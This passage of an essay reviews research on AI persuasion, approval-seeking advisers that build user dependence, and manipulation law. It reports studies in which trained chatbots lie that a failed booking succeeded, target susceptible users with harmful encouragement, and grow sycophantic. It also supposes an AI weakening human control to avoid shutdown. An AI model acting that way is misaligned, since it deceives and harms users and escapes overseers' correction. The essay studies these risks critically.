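Most of the effect fades within a month. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after that time. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, found something similar with chatbots that argued for candidates in real elections. In the American part of the study, described in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, more than 2,300 people talked to a chatbot for about six minutes in 2024. Harris supporters moved almost 4 points toward Trump after talking to a pro-Trump chatbot, and Trump supporters moved about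 2.3 points toward Harris after talking to a pro-Harris one. About a third of the effect remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study.

The longest follow-up comes from the contest with human experts. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to 2,782 of their participants, most of whom had taken part about ten months earlier. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, when participants received a new bonus four and a half months later, those who had talked to the AI gave no more than others.

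Conspiracy beliefs seem to be an exception. Costello and colleagues report that in their original 2024 experiments the drop in belief persisted for two months without substantial change. This may be because a person who has seen a specific piece of evidence refuted can't easily forget it, whereas views on tax or transport policy shift with the news, but nobody has tested that explanation.

How long the effects of manipulation last is unknown. Akbulut and colleagues measured beliefs and behavior right after the conversation, and so did *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative dialogues.

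The effect of repeated conversations matters more for agency than the effect of one, but there is hardly any evidence about it. In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italian adults talk to the same model about the same topic once a week for four weeks, and asked after each conversation how much it had changed their opinion. The paper describes the data but doesn't report whether opinions kept changing. The study also had no comparison group without AI, so it would be hard to separate the model's influence from the effect of thinking about the topic every week for a month.

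*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) found that people changed their stance less and less as a long conversation went on, and seldom after the twentieth turn. This suggests that prolonging an argument about one subject has diminishing returns. But someone who consults a chatbot every day asks it new questions, so its influence need not decline in the same way.

### Does persuasion by facts respect agency?

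According to Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote*, the chatbots in the two 2025 studies persuaded people more by making many factual claims than by psychological manipulation. If so, their influence may be rational persuasion rather than manipulation.

The conspiracy experiments support this view. The effect mostly vanished when the chatbot gave no evidence, and it held up when participants knew in advance that the chatbot would try to change their minds, so it didn't depend on concealment. Suppose a chatbot convinces a man that the moon landing was real by explaining that a rod along the top of the flag held it out. He hasn't lost agency, and he may have gained some, because accurate beliefs help him pursue his aims.

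But people must be able to reject bad reasons as well as accept good ones, and participants in the 2026 experiments were poor at this. Their suspicion that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it told them was false (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were about as persuasive as true ones and left people feeling just as well informed. People who can't tell true claims from false ones are still reasoning, but whoever controls the chatbot can decide which claims they reason from.

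The volume of claims makes checking harder still. Thirty-seven claims in a 14-minute conversation is more than two a minute, and looking up one could take more than a minute. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations of why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to this listener, or people may take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. The first two are compatible with rational persuasion. The third is close to manipulation, because the listener is responding to the number of claims rather than their content. Their data don't show which explanation is right. The brief chatbot in the conspiracy study is some evidence against the third, at least for that topic.

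Choosing which facts to present is a problem for agency even if every claim is true. Chatbots moved voters toward Trump or toward Harris, depending on which side the researchers had assigned. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, as well as to drop them. If a voter would have ended up supporting whichever candidate the chatbot argued for, she weighed real reasons, but somebody else chose her conclusion. Lawyers also argue for one side, and few people would say that jurors lose their agency by listening to them, but jurors hear from the opposing lawyer too.

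Even models instructed to be truthful can spread uneven inaccuracies because their knowledge varies by subject, according to a commentary on the voter study quoted in Nature Asia (2025).

Much depends on who has access to persuasive AI systems. If they are cheap, small charities could compete with rich ones, but if only governments and large companies can afford the best systems, those groups gain influence over everyone else. Even with equal access, the companies that build the models keep some power because they can decide which positions a model will argue for.

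On this evidence, a single conversation doesn't take away anyone's agency. A participant whose view of a policy differs by 2 points ten months later can still form her own aims, hear the other side and change her mind. The danger would come from one party supplying most of what she hears, on most subjects, for years. The experiments show that AI would be an effective tool for such a party, but not that such a party exists.

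### Would it work outside a paid survey?

The most obvious doubt is whether people would give a persuasive AI their attention outside an experiment. Participants in the 2026 experiments earned about £12 an hour, and few people would otherwise spend 15 minutes debating school taxes with a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues called this a critical bottleneck in 2025, and the later experiments don't remove it. Participants stayed longer than they had to, but they had already set the time aside. However, hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots voluntarily every week, sometimes about politics, though usually to ask their own questions rather than to hear a campaign speech.

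Weakly held opinions are also easier to change. The shifts on presidential candidates were 2 to 4 points, while a chatbot arguing about a Massachusetts ballot measure produced shifts of 10 points or more. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was larger among participants who knew less about the issue. In the finance experiment, the researchers had invented the funds, so participants could not have had settled views of them. The biggest laboratory effects therefore probably overstate how much AI would change people's views on things they care about. The conspiracy studies are evidence against this, since participants began about 80% sure of their theory, and even those who called it very important to them moved by 8 points.

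Some participants may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. That can't fully explain the results, because people also gave away real money and a small effect lasted for months. But King (2026) cautions in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's account of its own study, that behavior in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behavior outside it.

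Another difficulty is that, in all of these experiments, each participant heard from only one advocate per issue, with no rival to respond. A real voter also hears from the opposing campaign, the news and family. Whether opposing efforts would cancel out across a whole population is a separate question. Rivals could also accuse the chatbot of political bias. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a model is less persuasive when people believe it is politically biased. Labeling a message as AI-generated has not had that effect.

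Finally, all the human persuaders were strangers to the participants. A friend or a family doctor might do much better than a champion debater, because the listener already trusts them. But the participants had no history with the chatbots either, so these experiments don't measure how far someone would follow an AI adviser they had relied on for years.

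## How could an AI adviser that seeks only approval make people dependent on it?

Researchers have not yet measured how far people will follow an AI adviser after relying on it for years, but they can use a mathematical model to work out when an adviser would gain by making people follow it more. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) studies an AI that can only talk, and argues that people may ignore its advice less and less over time. This is a reply to some AI safety researchers, who have long thought such a system fairly safe because it can't act on the world itself and people are free to ignore it. For example, a driver checks her assistant's directions at first, but stops because they are usually right. A year later she still wants to go to the same places, but she has lost the habit of overruling the assistant.

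### How reliance grows in the model

In each round of Oberman's model, the adviser sends one message and the person makes one choice. A share *e* of her choices follows the advice, and otherwise she does what she would have done anyway. Reliance then changes according to this rule:

next *e* = (1 − *d*) × *e* + *h* × (1 − *e*)

Here *h* is how strongly the message builds reliance, and *d* is the rate at which reliance fades. Because of the factor (1 − *e*), a message has less effect on someone who already follows most of the advice. With *h* = 0.01 and no fading, the first message raises *e* from 0 to 0.01, but the same message adds only 0.005 when *e* is 0.5.

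The adviser can send two kinds of message. A plain answer is as helpful as possible and builds no reliance. A reliance-building message is more flattering or engaging but slightly less useful, so it earns a little less approval. The adviser's reward in each round is the approval for its message plus a bonus that rises with *e*. The bonus reflects Oberman's assumption that people who already defer to an adviser second-guess it less, and so rate the same answer higher.

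An adviser that builds reliance therefore gets less approval now but more in every later round. Whether the later gains outweigh the early loss depends on the adviser's discount factor, the number that multiplies the value of a reward for each round of delay. If the discount factor is 0.95, a point of approval in the next round is worth 0.95 points now, and a point two rounds away is worth about 0.90.

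### When building reliance pays

In Oberman's example, approval rises by 1 point per unit of reliance, a reliance-building message costs 0.1 points, *h* is 0.01, and reliance doesn't fade. The first such message adds 0.01 points to every later round. To get the present value of that gain, multiply 0.01 by the discount factor divided by one minus the discount factor:

- At 0.90, the gain is 0.01 × 0.90/0.10 = 0.09 points, which is less than the cost.
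- At 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909, the gain is 0.1 points and the adviser breaks even.
- At 0.95, the gain is 0.01 × 0.95/0.05 = 0.19 points, nearly twice the cost.

An adviser with a discount factor of 0.95 therefore starts building reliance. Each message is worth 0.19 × (1 − *e*) to it, which shrinks as *e* grows. The adviser stops when a message is worth no more than the 0.1 that the adviser gives up by sending it, which happens at an *e* of about 0.474. Since *e* equals 1 − 0.99^*k* after *k* messages, it reaches this point after 64 messages. From then on the adviser gives only plain answers, but the person still follows it in almost half of her choices. A more patient adviser, with a discount factor of 0.99, would continue until *e* reached about 0.90.

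In Oberman's example, a person chooses between a hard task that she values and an easy one. Left alone, she would always do the hard task, but the adviser's messages direct her to the easy one. At an *e* of 0.474, she can be sure of doing what she values in only about 53% of rounds. An adviser that always recommended the hard task would do her no harm, but she still couldn't resist if it changed its advice. Pettit has the same concern about kindly masters.

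The result is sensitive to the numbers. If reliance faded by 5% per round, the break-even discount factor would be 0.1/(0.01 + 0.095), or about 0.952, so an adviser with a discount factor of 0.95 would never start encouraging reliance. No adviser would if reliance added nothing to approval. Oberman assumes this effect on approval rather than measuring it, though approval ratings in real chats offer some evidence about it.

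### Caps and memory resets

A safety check at launch doesn't solve the problem, because reliance can grow from one message to the next. The check might correctly find that users ignore most of the advice, and every later message might look harmless. Oberman therefore considers two limits that the conversation can't change.

A cap holds *e* below a fixed level. With a cap of 0.2, the person in the example can be sure of doing what she values in at least 80% of rounds. But until *e* reaches the cap, the adviser still gains by building reliance.

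A reset, which Oberman describes as a memory wipe, returns *e* to zero after a fixed number of rounds. It works by leaving the adviser too few rounds to regain the points it loses by building reliance. In a 15-round session, the first reliance-building message can earn points in only 14 later rounds, for a total gain of 0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) = 0.0973 points. The adviser would lose 0.1 points by sending that message, so it never starts building reliance. With 16 rounds the gain is 0.1020 points, so it does start.

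This threshold has only a small effect in a 16-round session. Only the first such message is worth sending, because a second would gain the adviser about 0.096 points. Reliance would reach 0.01 before the next wipe. The adviser would build more reliance in longer sessions.

A reset doesn't limit the adviser's influence within a session, which could be large if the user is trusting from the start. The reset's effect also depends on what it erases. In the model, *e* describes the user's behavior, and deleting a chatbot's records doesn't delete her habit of asking it what to do. Oberman allows for this by letting *e* restart above zero, but then the reset leaves much of her reliance in place.

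Neither limit undoes what has already happened. Someone who sold her house on an adviser's recommendation doesn't get it back when the memory is wiped. Even a strict cap can allow a serious mistake if the adviser has enough chances. Suppose the adviser urges the same irreversible step in every round, and a person has only a 5% chance of following the advice each time. The chance that she has taken the step after 60 rounds is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

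Both limits also make the adviser less useful. A cap blocks good advice along with bad, and a tutor that forgets its student every 15 exchanges can't build on last week's lesson.

### What the model leaves out

Oberman calls the rule for reliance a caricature. It uses a single number for all of a person's reliance, although someone might trust a chatbot about recipes and ignore its advice about money. The modelled person also either follows the advice or does what she would have done anyway. She never uses it to form her own plan, as a driver might if she guesses that a suggested detour means traffic ahead and takes a third road.

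It is pessimistic to assume, as in this model, that bad advice doesn't reduce reliance and that the person has no rival adviser to switch to. The assumptions that her own skills never fade and her wants stay fixed are optimistic. Deskilling would lower what she could achieve alone, and neither a cap nor a reset would restore that ability. Because her wants are fixed, the model can describe declawing but not wireheading.

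### Do trained models behave this way?

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update did well in tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, so OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt something was slightly off. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28.

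Flattery can earn approval immediately, so GPT-4o's flattery isn't evidence that it was building reliance to win approval later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimizing language models for people's well-being, also identifies short-term approval as the problem. In Oberman's model, however, giving later approval more weight is what makes it worthwhile for an adviser to build dependence. A longer horizon would help if people came to regret their reliance and gave lower ratings, but it would do harm if dependent users stayed satisfied.

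Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested approval training more directly in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama toward the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones.

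Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Admitting the error earned poor ratings, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In a therapy setting, it learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence when users wanted approval for them.

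Most real users are unlikely to reward such therapy, so the researchers reduced the share of simulated users who did. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encouraged harmful behavior with them, while treating the other 98% properly.

The safeguards worked poorly:

- *Adding safety data.* Ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the training data.
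- *Filtering the training data.* The researchers had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying and learned to steer people away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.
- *Testing the finished model.* Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model when 2% of users were susceptible.

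This study's biggest weakness is that its users were simulated. The researchers told them to reward harmful replies, so the results show how such ratings affect a model during training, not how often people give them. Williams and colleagues reply that a few such people would be enough to teach a model this behavior. They also cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and others in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead real evaluators about whether answers were correct.

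Later work suggests that when a chatbot can't tell which users are susceptible, it may validate everyone more instead of singling those users out. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with simulated users, some of whom secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They tested it on 1,000 Reddit posts by people asking whether they were to blame for a conflict, and used the forum's verdicts to identify who was at fault. Before this training, the model sided with 34% of the at-fault posters. That figure rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of validation-seekers in training, and didn't rise when there were none.

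Asking for honesty hardly helped. The model's tendency to side with at-fault posters rose by 11 points when they asked it to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 when they made no request. It could still tell who was at fault as well as before, but it had become more willing to side with everyone. When the researchers let it see users' goals during training, it mostly targeted those who wanted validation, as in the earlier experiments. Real users rarely say they want validation, so training on their reactions might well affect people who would rather have criticism.

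Experiments with simulated users may also understate a feedback loop between real people and chatbots. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that people and models made each other more sycophantic as a conversation went on, although the people's sycophancy rose only gently. But when a simulated user became more sycophantic, the model became less so at its next turn.

Approval training is probably not the only source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites evidence of sycophancy in models that have learned only from text, though that finding didn't hold for OpenAI's models. But Zhang and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that feedback can add to sycophancy, because they changed only the mix of users.

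None of these experiments tests Oberman's main prediction, that an adviser would give up approval now to make people more reliant later. Williams and colleagues mostly trained on conversations of one or two turns. When they tried up to ten, training became unstable and harmful behavior didn't increase much. Better training methods could change that, and companies already have reasons to optimize over longer periods. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), a paper on recommending Pinterest posts, defines the ideal objective as keeping users over time, with a discount factor that can be as high as 1, which gives later rewards the same weight as immediate ones. In practice it uses a simpler substitute.

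### Systems that gain by changing their users

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that solving this problem by restricting a system to immediate rewards is harder than it sounds. Its example is a news service that scores better when it correctly predicts what users will click. The service can improve its predictions, or it can make its users more predictable by changing their interests or driving some of them away. Because the score rewards both strategies, the service can adopt the second without anyone programming it to.

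Researchers tested this with a game in which a learning program either cooperates or defects in each round. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains one point in the next round, so it resembles a message that builds reliance. The researchers set the program to count only the current round, which should make it defect every time, and with basic training methods it did.

The researchers then added an outer layer of selection, training many copies at once and regularly replacing the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. The programs often learned to cooperate, partly because those that had cooperated earlier were now benefiting from it and so survived. A developer could therefore set the discount factor to zero and still get a system that gives up immediate reward for later reward. A company that tried several versions of a chatbot and kept the one that users returned to most might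 be making a similar selection without realizing it.

Krueger and colleagues also tried to remedy this by moving the programs between copies of the game, so that one program's investment benefited another. This reduced cooperation to near its usual level in most versions. The remedy didn't work well in a simulated news service, where the outer selection had made users' interests drift faster and further. The researchers had built the simulation so that showing users a topic made them more interested in it. The experiment therefore shows that a training method can exploit people's changeable interests, but it doesn't measure how changeable real readers' interests are.

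### Which wants should an adviser serve?

An instruction to give people what they want is ambiguous if the adviser can change what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then be satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

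Carroll and colleagues represent such cases by letting the way a person scores outcomes change along with her wants. In another example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if he saw them he would become a believer and want more. The system loses 100 points for showing him the first one, because he still dislikes it, and gains 100 for each one after that. A system that adds up his reactions as they occur has a positive total from the third step on, so its best strategy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

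Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would prevent this, but the same rule fails for Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible rules and find a problem with each.

| Whose judgment counts | Main problem |
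|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system gains by making her easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person's at the start | It can hold her to wants she would have outgrown |
| That of the person she would have become without AI | It gives up on helping her improve on that path, and can still influence her badly |
| The person's at each moment, with no influence on how her wants develop | There may be almost nothing the system can do |
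| The person's now, looking only one step ahead | It can still reward clickbait and other quick tricks |
| That of one "correct" version of her | Somebody has to decide which version is correct |
| Every version's, each of which must do at least as well as without AI | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Changing how far ahead the system looks doesn't solve the problem either. A short horizon would protect Bob, since the system benefits from influencing him only after three steps. But it would favor clickbait, which gets a click today and loses the user's trust later. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

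They regard the usual training on human feedback as closest to letting the person judge at the end, because people rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. Their examples are deliberately simple and don't show how often real systems change what people want. But they show that more accurate ratings wouldn't be enough, because Alice really is satisfied.

Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wants are changing without a theory of which wants should take priority. Alice's assistant could remind her of her first request and let her decide. But if its only reward were her approval, it would have little incentive to remind her when that was likely to annoy her.

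## Does a mass loss of agency require malicious intent?

A mass loss of agency doesn't require malice, at least in principle. In Oberman's model, an adviser that seeks only approval can gain by making people dependent on it, although nobody wishes them harm. People could also cause such a loss deliberately, or an AI system could cause one while pursuing its own aims. The three cases would look different to anyone trying to detect or stop them.

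| | People steering others | An AI with its own aims | A process nobody intends |
|---|---|---|---|
| What drives it | Profit or power | People could interfere with its aims | Rewards for attention or approval |
| Who benefits | Whoever controls the system | Possibly no human | Often the provider, and users in the short run |
| How fast it could move | As fast as the controller can reach people | Very fast, or slowly to avoid notice | Usually as fast as people adopt the product |
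| What trace it leaves | Plans, contracts, instructions | Activity logs, unless it hides its tracks | Trends in what people do |

### People who steer others

A company can deliberately steer people without wishing to harm them. Uber's drivers choose their own hours, so the company can't order them to stay on the road. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) describe in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* how its app instead reminded drivers of their progress toward an earnings goal when they tried to log off. Uber presumably wanted more cars on the road and had nothing against the drivers.

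The best-known political example is Cambridge Analytica, a firm that claimed to tailor advertisements to voters' personality traits, using online quizzes and data on their social media use. Critics accused it of profiling voters in several countries and exploiting their "inner demons". The firm's aims are much better documented than its success. It sold persuasion, so it had reason to exaggerate, and in Hackenburg and colleagues' later experiments, giving a chatbot personal details about people hardly made it more persuasive.

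Deliberate campaigns tend to leave documents. In 2017 an Australian newspaper exposed internal Facebook papers about the company's alleged ability to detect when teenagers felt insecure or useless. Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements but, as Susser and colleagues point out, it didn't deny that it could.

A government could use AI to do without people's cooperation. Rulers have always needed soldiers and clerks, who could refuse to carry out orders. If machines did their work, citizens might still know what they wanted but no longer be able to resist the government by refusing to work for it.

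### An AI with its own aims

An AI system with almost any long-term aim might have a reason to weaken people's control, because people could switch it off or change its aim. Making them dependent or content might provoke less resistance than force. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) uses the example of the film *Ex Machina*, in which an android feigns love for a software engineer so that he will help her escape, then leaves him to die. No AI system is known to have done anything comparable to a whole population.

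It could be hard to distinguish a system that aims to influence people from one that merely repeats what its training rewarded. Either might make a news service's readers more predictable, as in Krueger and colleagues' example. One possible test would be to stop rewarding the influence and block the system's usual method. A system with an aim should then try another method, while one that has only learned a habit should not.

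### A process that nobody intends

In Krueger and colleagues' example, the news service can gain by changing its readers, even though nobody planned this. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) adds that this incentive depends on how easily a system can influence people. If a system has little power over people, the effort of trying to change them outweighs the benefit. This suggests that a training method that is harmless today could become harmful as systems become more persuasive.

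If no one intended a mass loss of agency, investigators would have to look for trends, such as users choosing from an ever narrower range of options, because there would be no plan to find. A company might have the evidence in its own data for years without recognizing it.

### Does manipulation need a manipulator?

Suppose a video service trains a recommender to maximize viewing time. Through trial and error, the recommender learns that showing some people clips about betrayal after midnight keeps them watching for hours. These people have all recently been through a breakup, but no engineer knows this, and the software has no concept of a breakup. Philosophers disagree about whether this is manipulation.

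Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities. The recommender's influence is hidden and exploits a vulnerability, but nobody meant to target heartbroken people, so this isn't manipulation on a strict reading. It might count on a looser reading, because the company did intend to influence what people watched and left the choice of method to the software.

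Online influence can also be as open as nagging or a guilt trip. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, imagines Marianne, a moderate Republican who knows that radical Twitter accounts are trying to make her angry but gets angry anyway. Susser and colleagues argue that people can take an influence into account once they know about it. They often can, but knowing why a feed is absorbing doesn't always help someone close it. Klenk also worries that their definition encourages governments to educate users when they should be restraining companies.

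Robert Noggle's approach to manipulation starts from what happens in the victim's mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in 1996 he described manipulative action as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. For example, a belief falls short if it is false, and attention falls short if it dwells on something of little relevance to the choice. In 2025 Noggle proposed a broader account, in which manipulation works by inducing a mistake. One such mistake is acting against one's better judgment, as when a viewer who means to go to bed watches another clip.

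Noggle's approach fits the viewer well but the recommender badly. In the 1996 version, the manipulator tries to induce a state that he himself regards as faulty, but the recommender has no views about what deserves attention. Other philosophers judge the fault by objective standards, which removes that difficulty, but someone must still try to induce the faulty state. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) likewise describes Noggle's account as requiring an agent to influence someone intentionally.

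Klenk requires less. For him, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and doesn't care whether the method shows that person any reasons for it. The video service meets both conditions, because it aims to keep people watching and uses whatever clips achieve that. It needn't know about the breakups or wish anyone harm, although it must still aim to influence people.

The account also suggests a practical test. Klenk asks whether the designers of Headspace, a meditation app, would still have chosen its reminders if they hadn't shown users any reason to meditate. If the designers wanted the reminders only to increase use of the app, the reminders are manipulative. A drawback is that much ordinary selling, and much of what parents do with small children, then counts as manipulation. Klenk accepts this and says manipulation isn't always wrong. But in that case calling something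 manipulation settles little, because people still have to work out which cases are harmful.

In his 2022 chapter, Klenk treats whether someone manipulates and whether someone else has been manipulated as separate questions. Because Iago has deceived him, Othello wrongly believes that his wife is unfaithful. If Iago were a robot, Othello's state of mind would be the same. If Othello had got the idea from a bad dream, his belief would be just as false, but he wouldn't have been manipulated. Klenk concludes that people are manipulated when an injustice explains what they do, and that technology without any intentions can be the source of that injustice. Whether the viewer has been manipulated then depends on what a video service owes its users, which is at least as controversial as the definition of manipulation.

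Researchers have to test AI models before philosophers agree on whether manipulation requires intent. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as deliberate, but they also counted the manipulative tactics their model used without being prompted to. If manipulation is judged by how a system works, the recommender manipulates its viewers regardless of what anyone intended.

People who are manipulated haven't necessarily lost their agency. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers have to test whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. A viewer who loses one night's sleep can still run his own life, but perhaps not if he loses sleep every night for a year.

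### When an AI does what people intend

Much AI safety research aims at intent alignment, which means making a system do what its users intend. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that this isn't enough, even if the system is truthful and has no desire for power. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. An intent-aligned system recommends whatever it expects people to judge best, given their goals.
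2. People's goals depend partly on the world around them, which includes the system's recommendations.
3. Simple, predictable goals are easier to satisfy than complicated ones.
4. A system that optimizes for satisfied users will therefore push people toward simpler goals.
5. People may not notice, because they can feel in control without being in control.

To support the last step, they cite psychological research on the sense of agency, the feeling of causing one's own actions. One theory holds that the brain compares what it expected to happen with what did happen, and produces this feeling when they match. This comparison helps people tell whether they moved their own arm or someone else moved it, but not where the wish to move it came from.

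Mitelut and colleagues illustrate the argument with simulations in which a person repeatedly chooses among four options. In the first simulation, the options pay 1, 4, 10 or 100 points, with chances of 100%, 25%, 10% and 1%, so each is worth 1 point on average. The simulated person chooses at random, while an AI observes and estimates which option is best. Over ten runs of 10,000 choices, the AI favored the options 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time. The options were equally good, but a recent run of luck can make one look better than it is.

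In the next simulation, outside events randomly raised or lowered how much the person valued each of the four options. The person mostly kept using all four. The researchers then added an AI that slightly raised the value of whichever option it predicted the person would like best. Each nudge was 1/200 as strong as the random influences, but the person eventually chose one option almost every time.

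A weak but steady influence can have this effect because random pushes mostly cancel out. After 10,000 random pushes of equal strength, a value has typically moved about as far as 100 pushes in one direction would move it. A nudge 1/200 as strong, repeated 10,000 times in one direction, moves it as far as 50 of those full-strength pushes would. The AI also tends to keep favoring the same option because its earlier nudges have made that option more valuable.

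The simulated person earned more reward with the AI than without it, so she did well by her own standards. The only loss was that she no longer tended to choose anything else. Some people narrow their lives in this way because they have found what they love, so a smaller range of choices doesn't prove that someone has lost agency.

The simulations show that a small, consistent influence can be powerful, but not that real AI systems have such an influence. The researchers assumed in the simulations that a recommendation makes an option more valuable, and they call the result a toy example. Their claim that intent-aligned systems will necessarily deplete agency is much stronger than this evidence supports.

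Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems to serve the user's intention and also preserve the goals that people could still achieve. They give each available goal a value and add up the values. A large gain in one goal could then offset the loss of another, so they penalize any fall in a goal's value.

The formula doesn't quite achieve this. Suppose a woman's painting and her friendships are worth 5 points each, and an AI proposes a plan that raises painting to 12 but ends every friendship, so her total rises from 10 to 12. The penalty multiplies only the value left in her friendships, which is zero, so the plan still scores 12. The penalty should instead depend on how much she loses. With a penalty of 2 for each lost point, the plan would score 12 − 10 = 2, which is less than her current 10, and the AI would reject it.

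A bigger difficulty is predicting how each action will affect what people can do later. Mitelut and colleagues concede that doing this perfectly may be impossible, and suggest checking actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a start. They also think AI systems will increasingly have to make these judgments, because people won't be able to follow the consequences. Protecting people's options this way would mean letting AI systems decide which options are worth protecting.

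### Would respecting considered wants be enough?

The best reply is that people already want to keep their agency. A commenter on an online summary of *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* argued that an AI that learned human values should learn this one too, and would therefore leave people several good options. On this view, the simulated AI fails because it serves whatever the person values at the moment. If it served the wants she would endorse after careful thought, it would not narrow her options, because she wouldn't want it to.

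The post's author broadly agreed but answered that agency needs special priority, because otherwise a system will trade it away for other things people value. He added that human values are flexible and that biology sets no firm limit on how far they can shrink.

The simulations don't settle this disagreement. The researchers tried an AI that knew only the person's original values, and it still narrowed her choices, although less. But those values were about the four options and didn't include a wish to keep all four open, so this wasn't a fair test of the reply. When the researchers put a hard limit on how far the AI could shift any value, the options stayed open. An AI that had learned that people want to keep their options might stay within a similar limit without anyone imposing it.

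The reply is therefore persuasive about an ideal system, but less reassuring about systems that learn from people's reactions to one answer at a time. Hardly anyone gives a good restaurant recommendation a lower rating because it makes them slightly less adventurous. The reply also leaves open Carroll and colleagues' question of which version of a person to listen to, because an AI may already have influenced what that person would endorse after careful thought.

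### What EU law prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain uses of AI outright. One ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if all of the following are true:

- The system has the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behavior.
- It appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision.
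- They make a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have made.
- This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Another ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It has the same "objective or effect" wording and also requires significant harm, but it doesn't require any particular technique. Companies that break either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

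Because an effect is enough, a company can break the law without wanting to distort anyone's behavior, and the Act's preamble confirms that nobody needs to intend the harm. But the word "purposefully" seems to require some intent. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written before the Act became law, discusses a definition of intent that could apply to machines, under which a system has intent if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective. This definition excludes accidents but includes systematic manipulation, whether or not the machine has a mind. The video recommender would probably qualify if it planned a sequence of clips to keep someone watching, but it might not if it only ranked clips by predicted viewing time.

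The European Commission's guidelines, published in February 2025, also take a broad view, recognizing that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or by gaming human feedback, without anyone intending it. The guidelines aren't binding, so the courts will ultimately decide how to interpret the law. Authorities couldn't impose fines until August 2025, and many member states missed that month's deadline for naming the authorities responsible for enforcement.

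The requirement of significant harm leaves the largest gap. The preamble includes harm that accumulates over time, so the harm need not be sudden. But it focuses mainly on damage to health and finances, and a contented person who has stopped pursuing her aims may have suffered neither. Akbulut and colleagues note that harm too slight to matter much to one person could still be serious across a society.

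The bans would probably do little to protect the heartbroken viewers. A recent breakup is not a disability or, on most readings, a social or economic situation, and a few lost nights of sleep are unlikely to count as significant harm. The bans also don't cover growing reliance on honest advice, or persuasion by an overwhelming number of accurate facts, because neither necessarily involves a forbidden technique or exploits a listed vulnerability.

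### What intent changes

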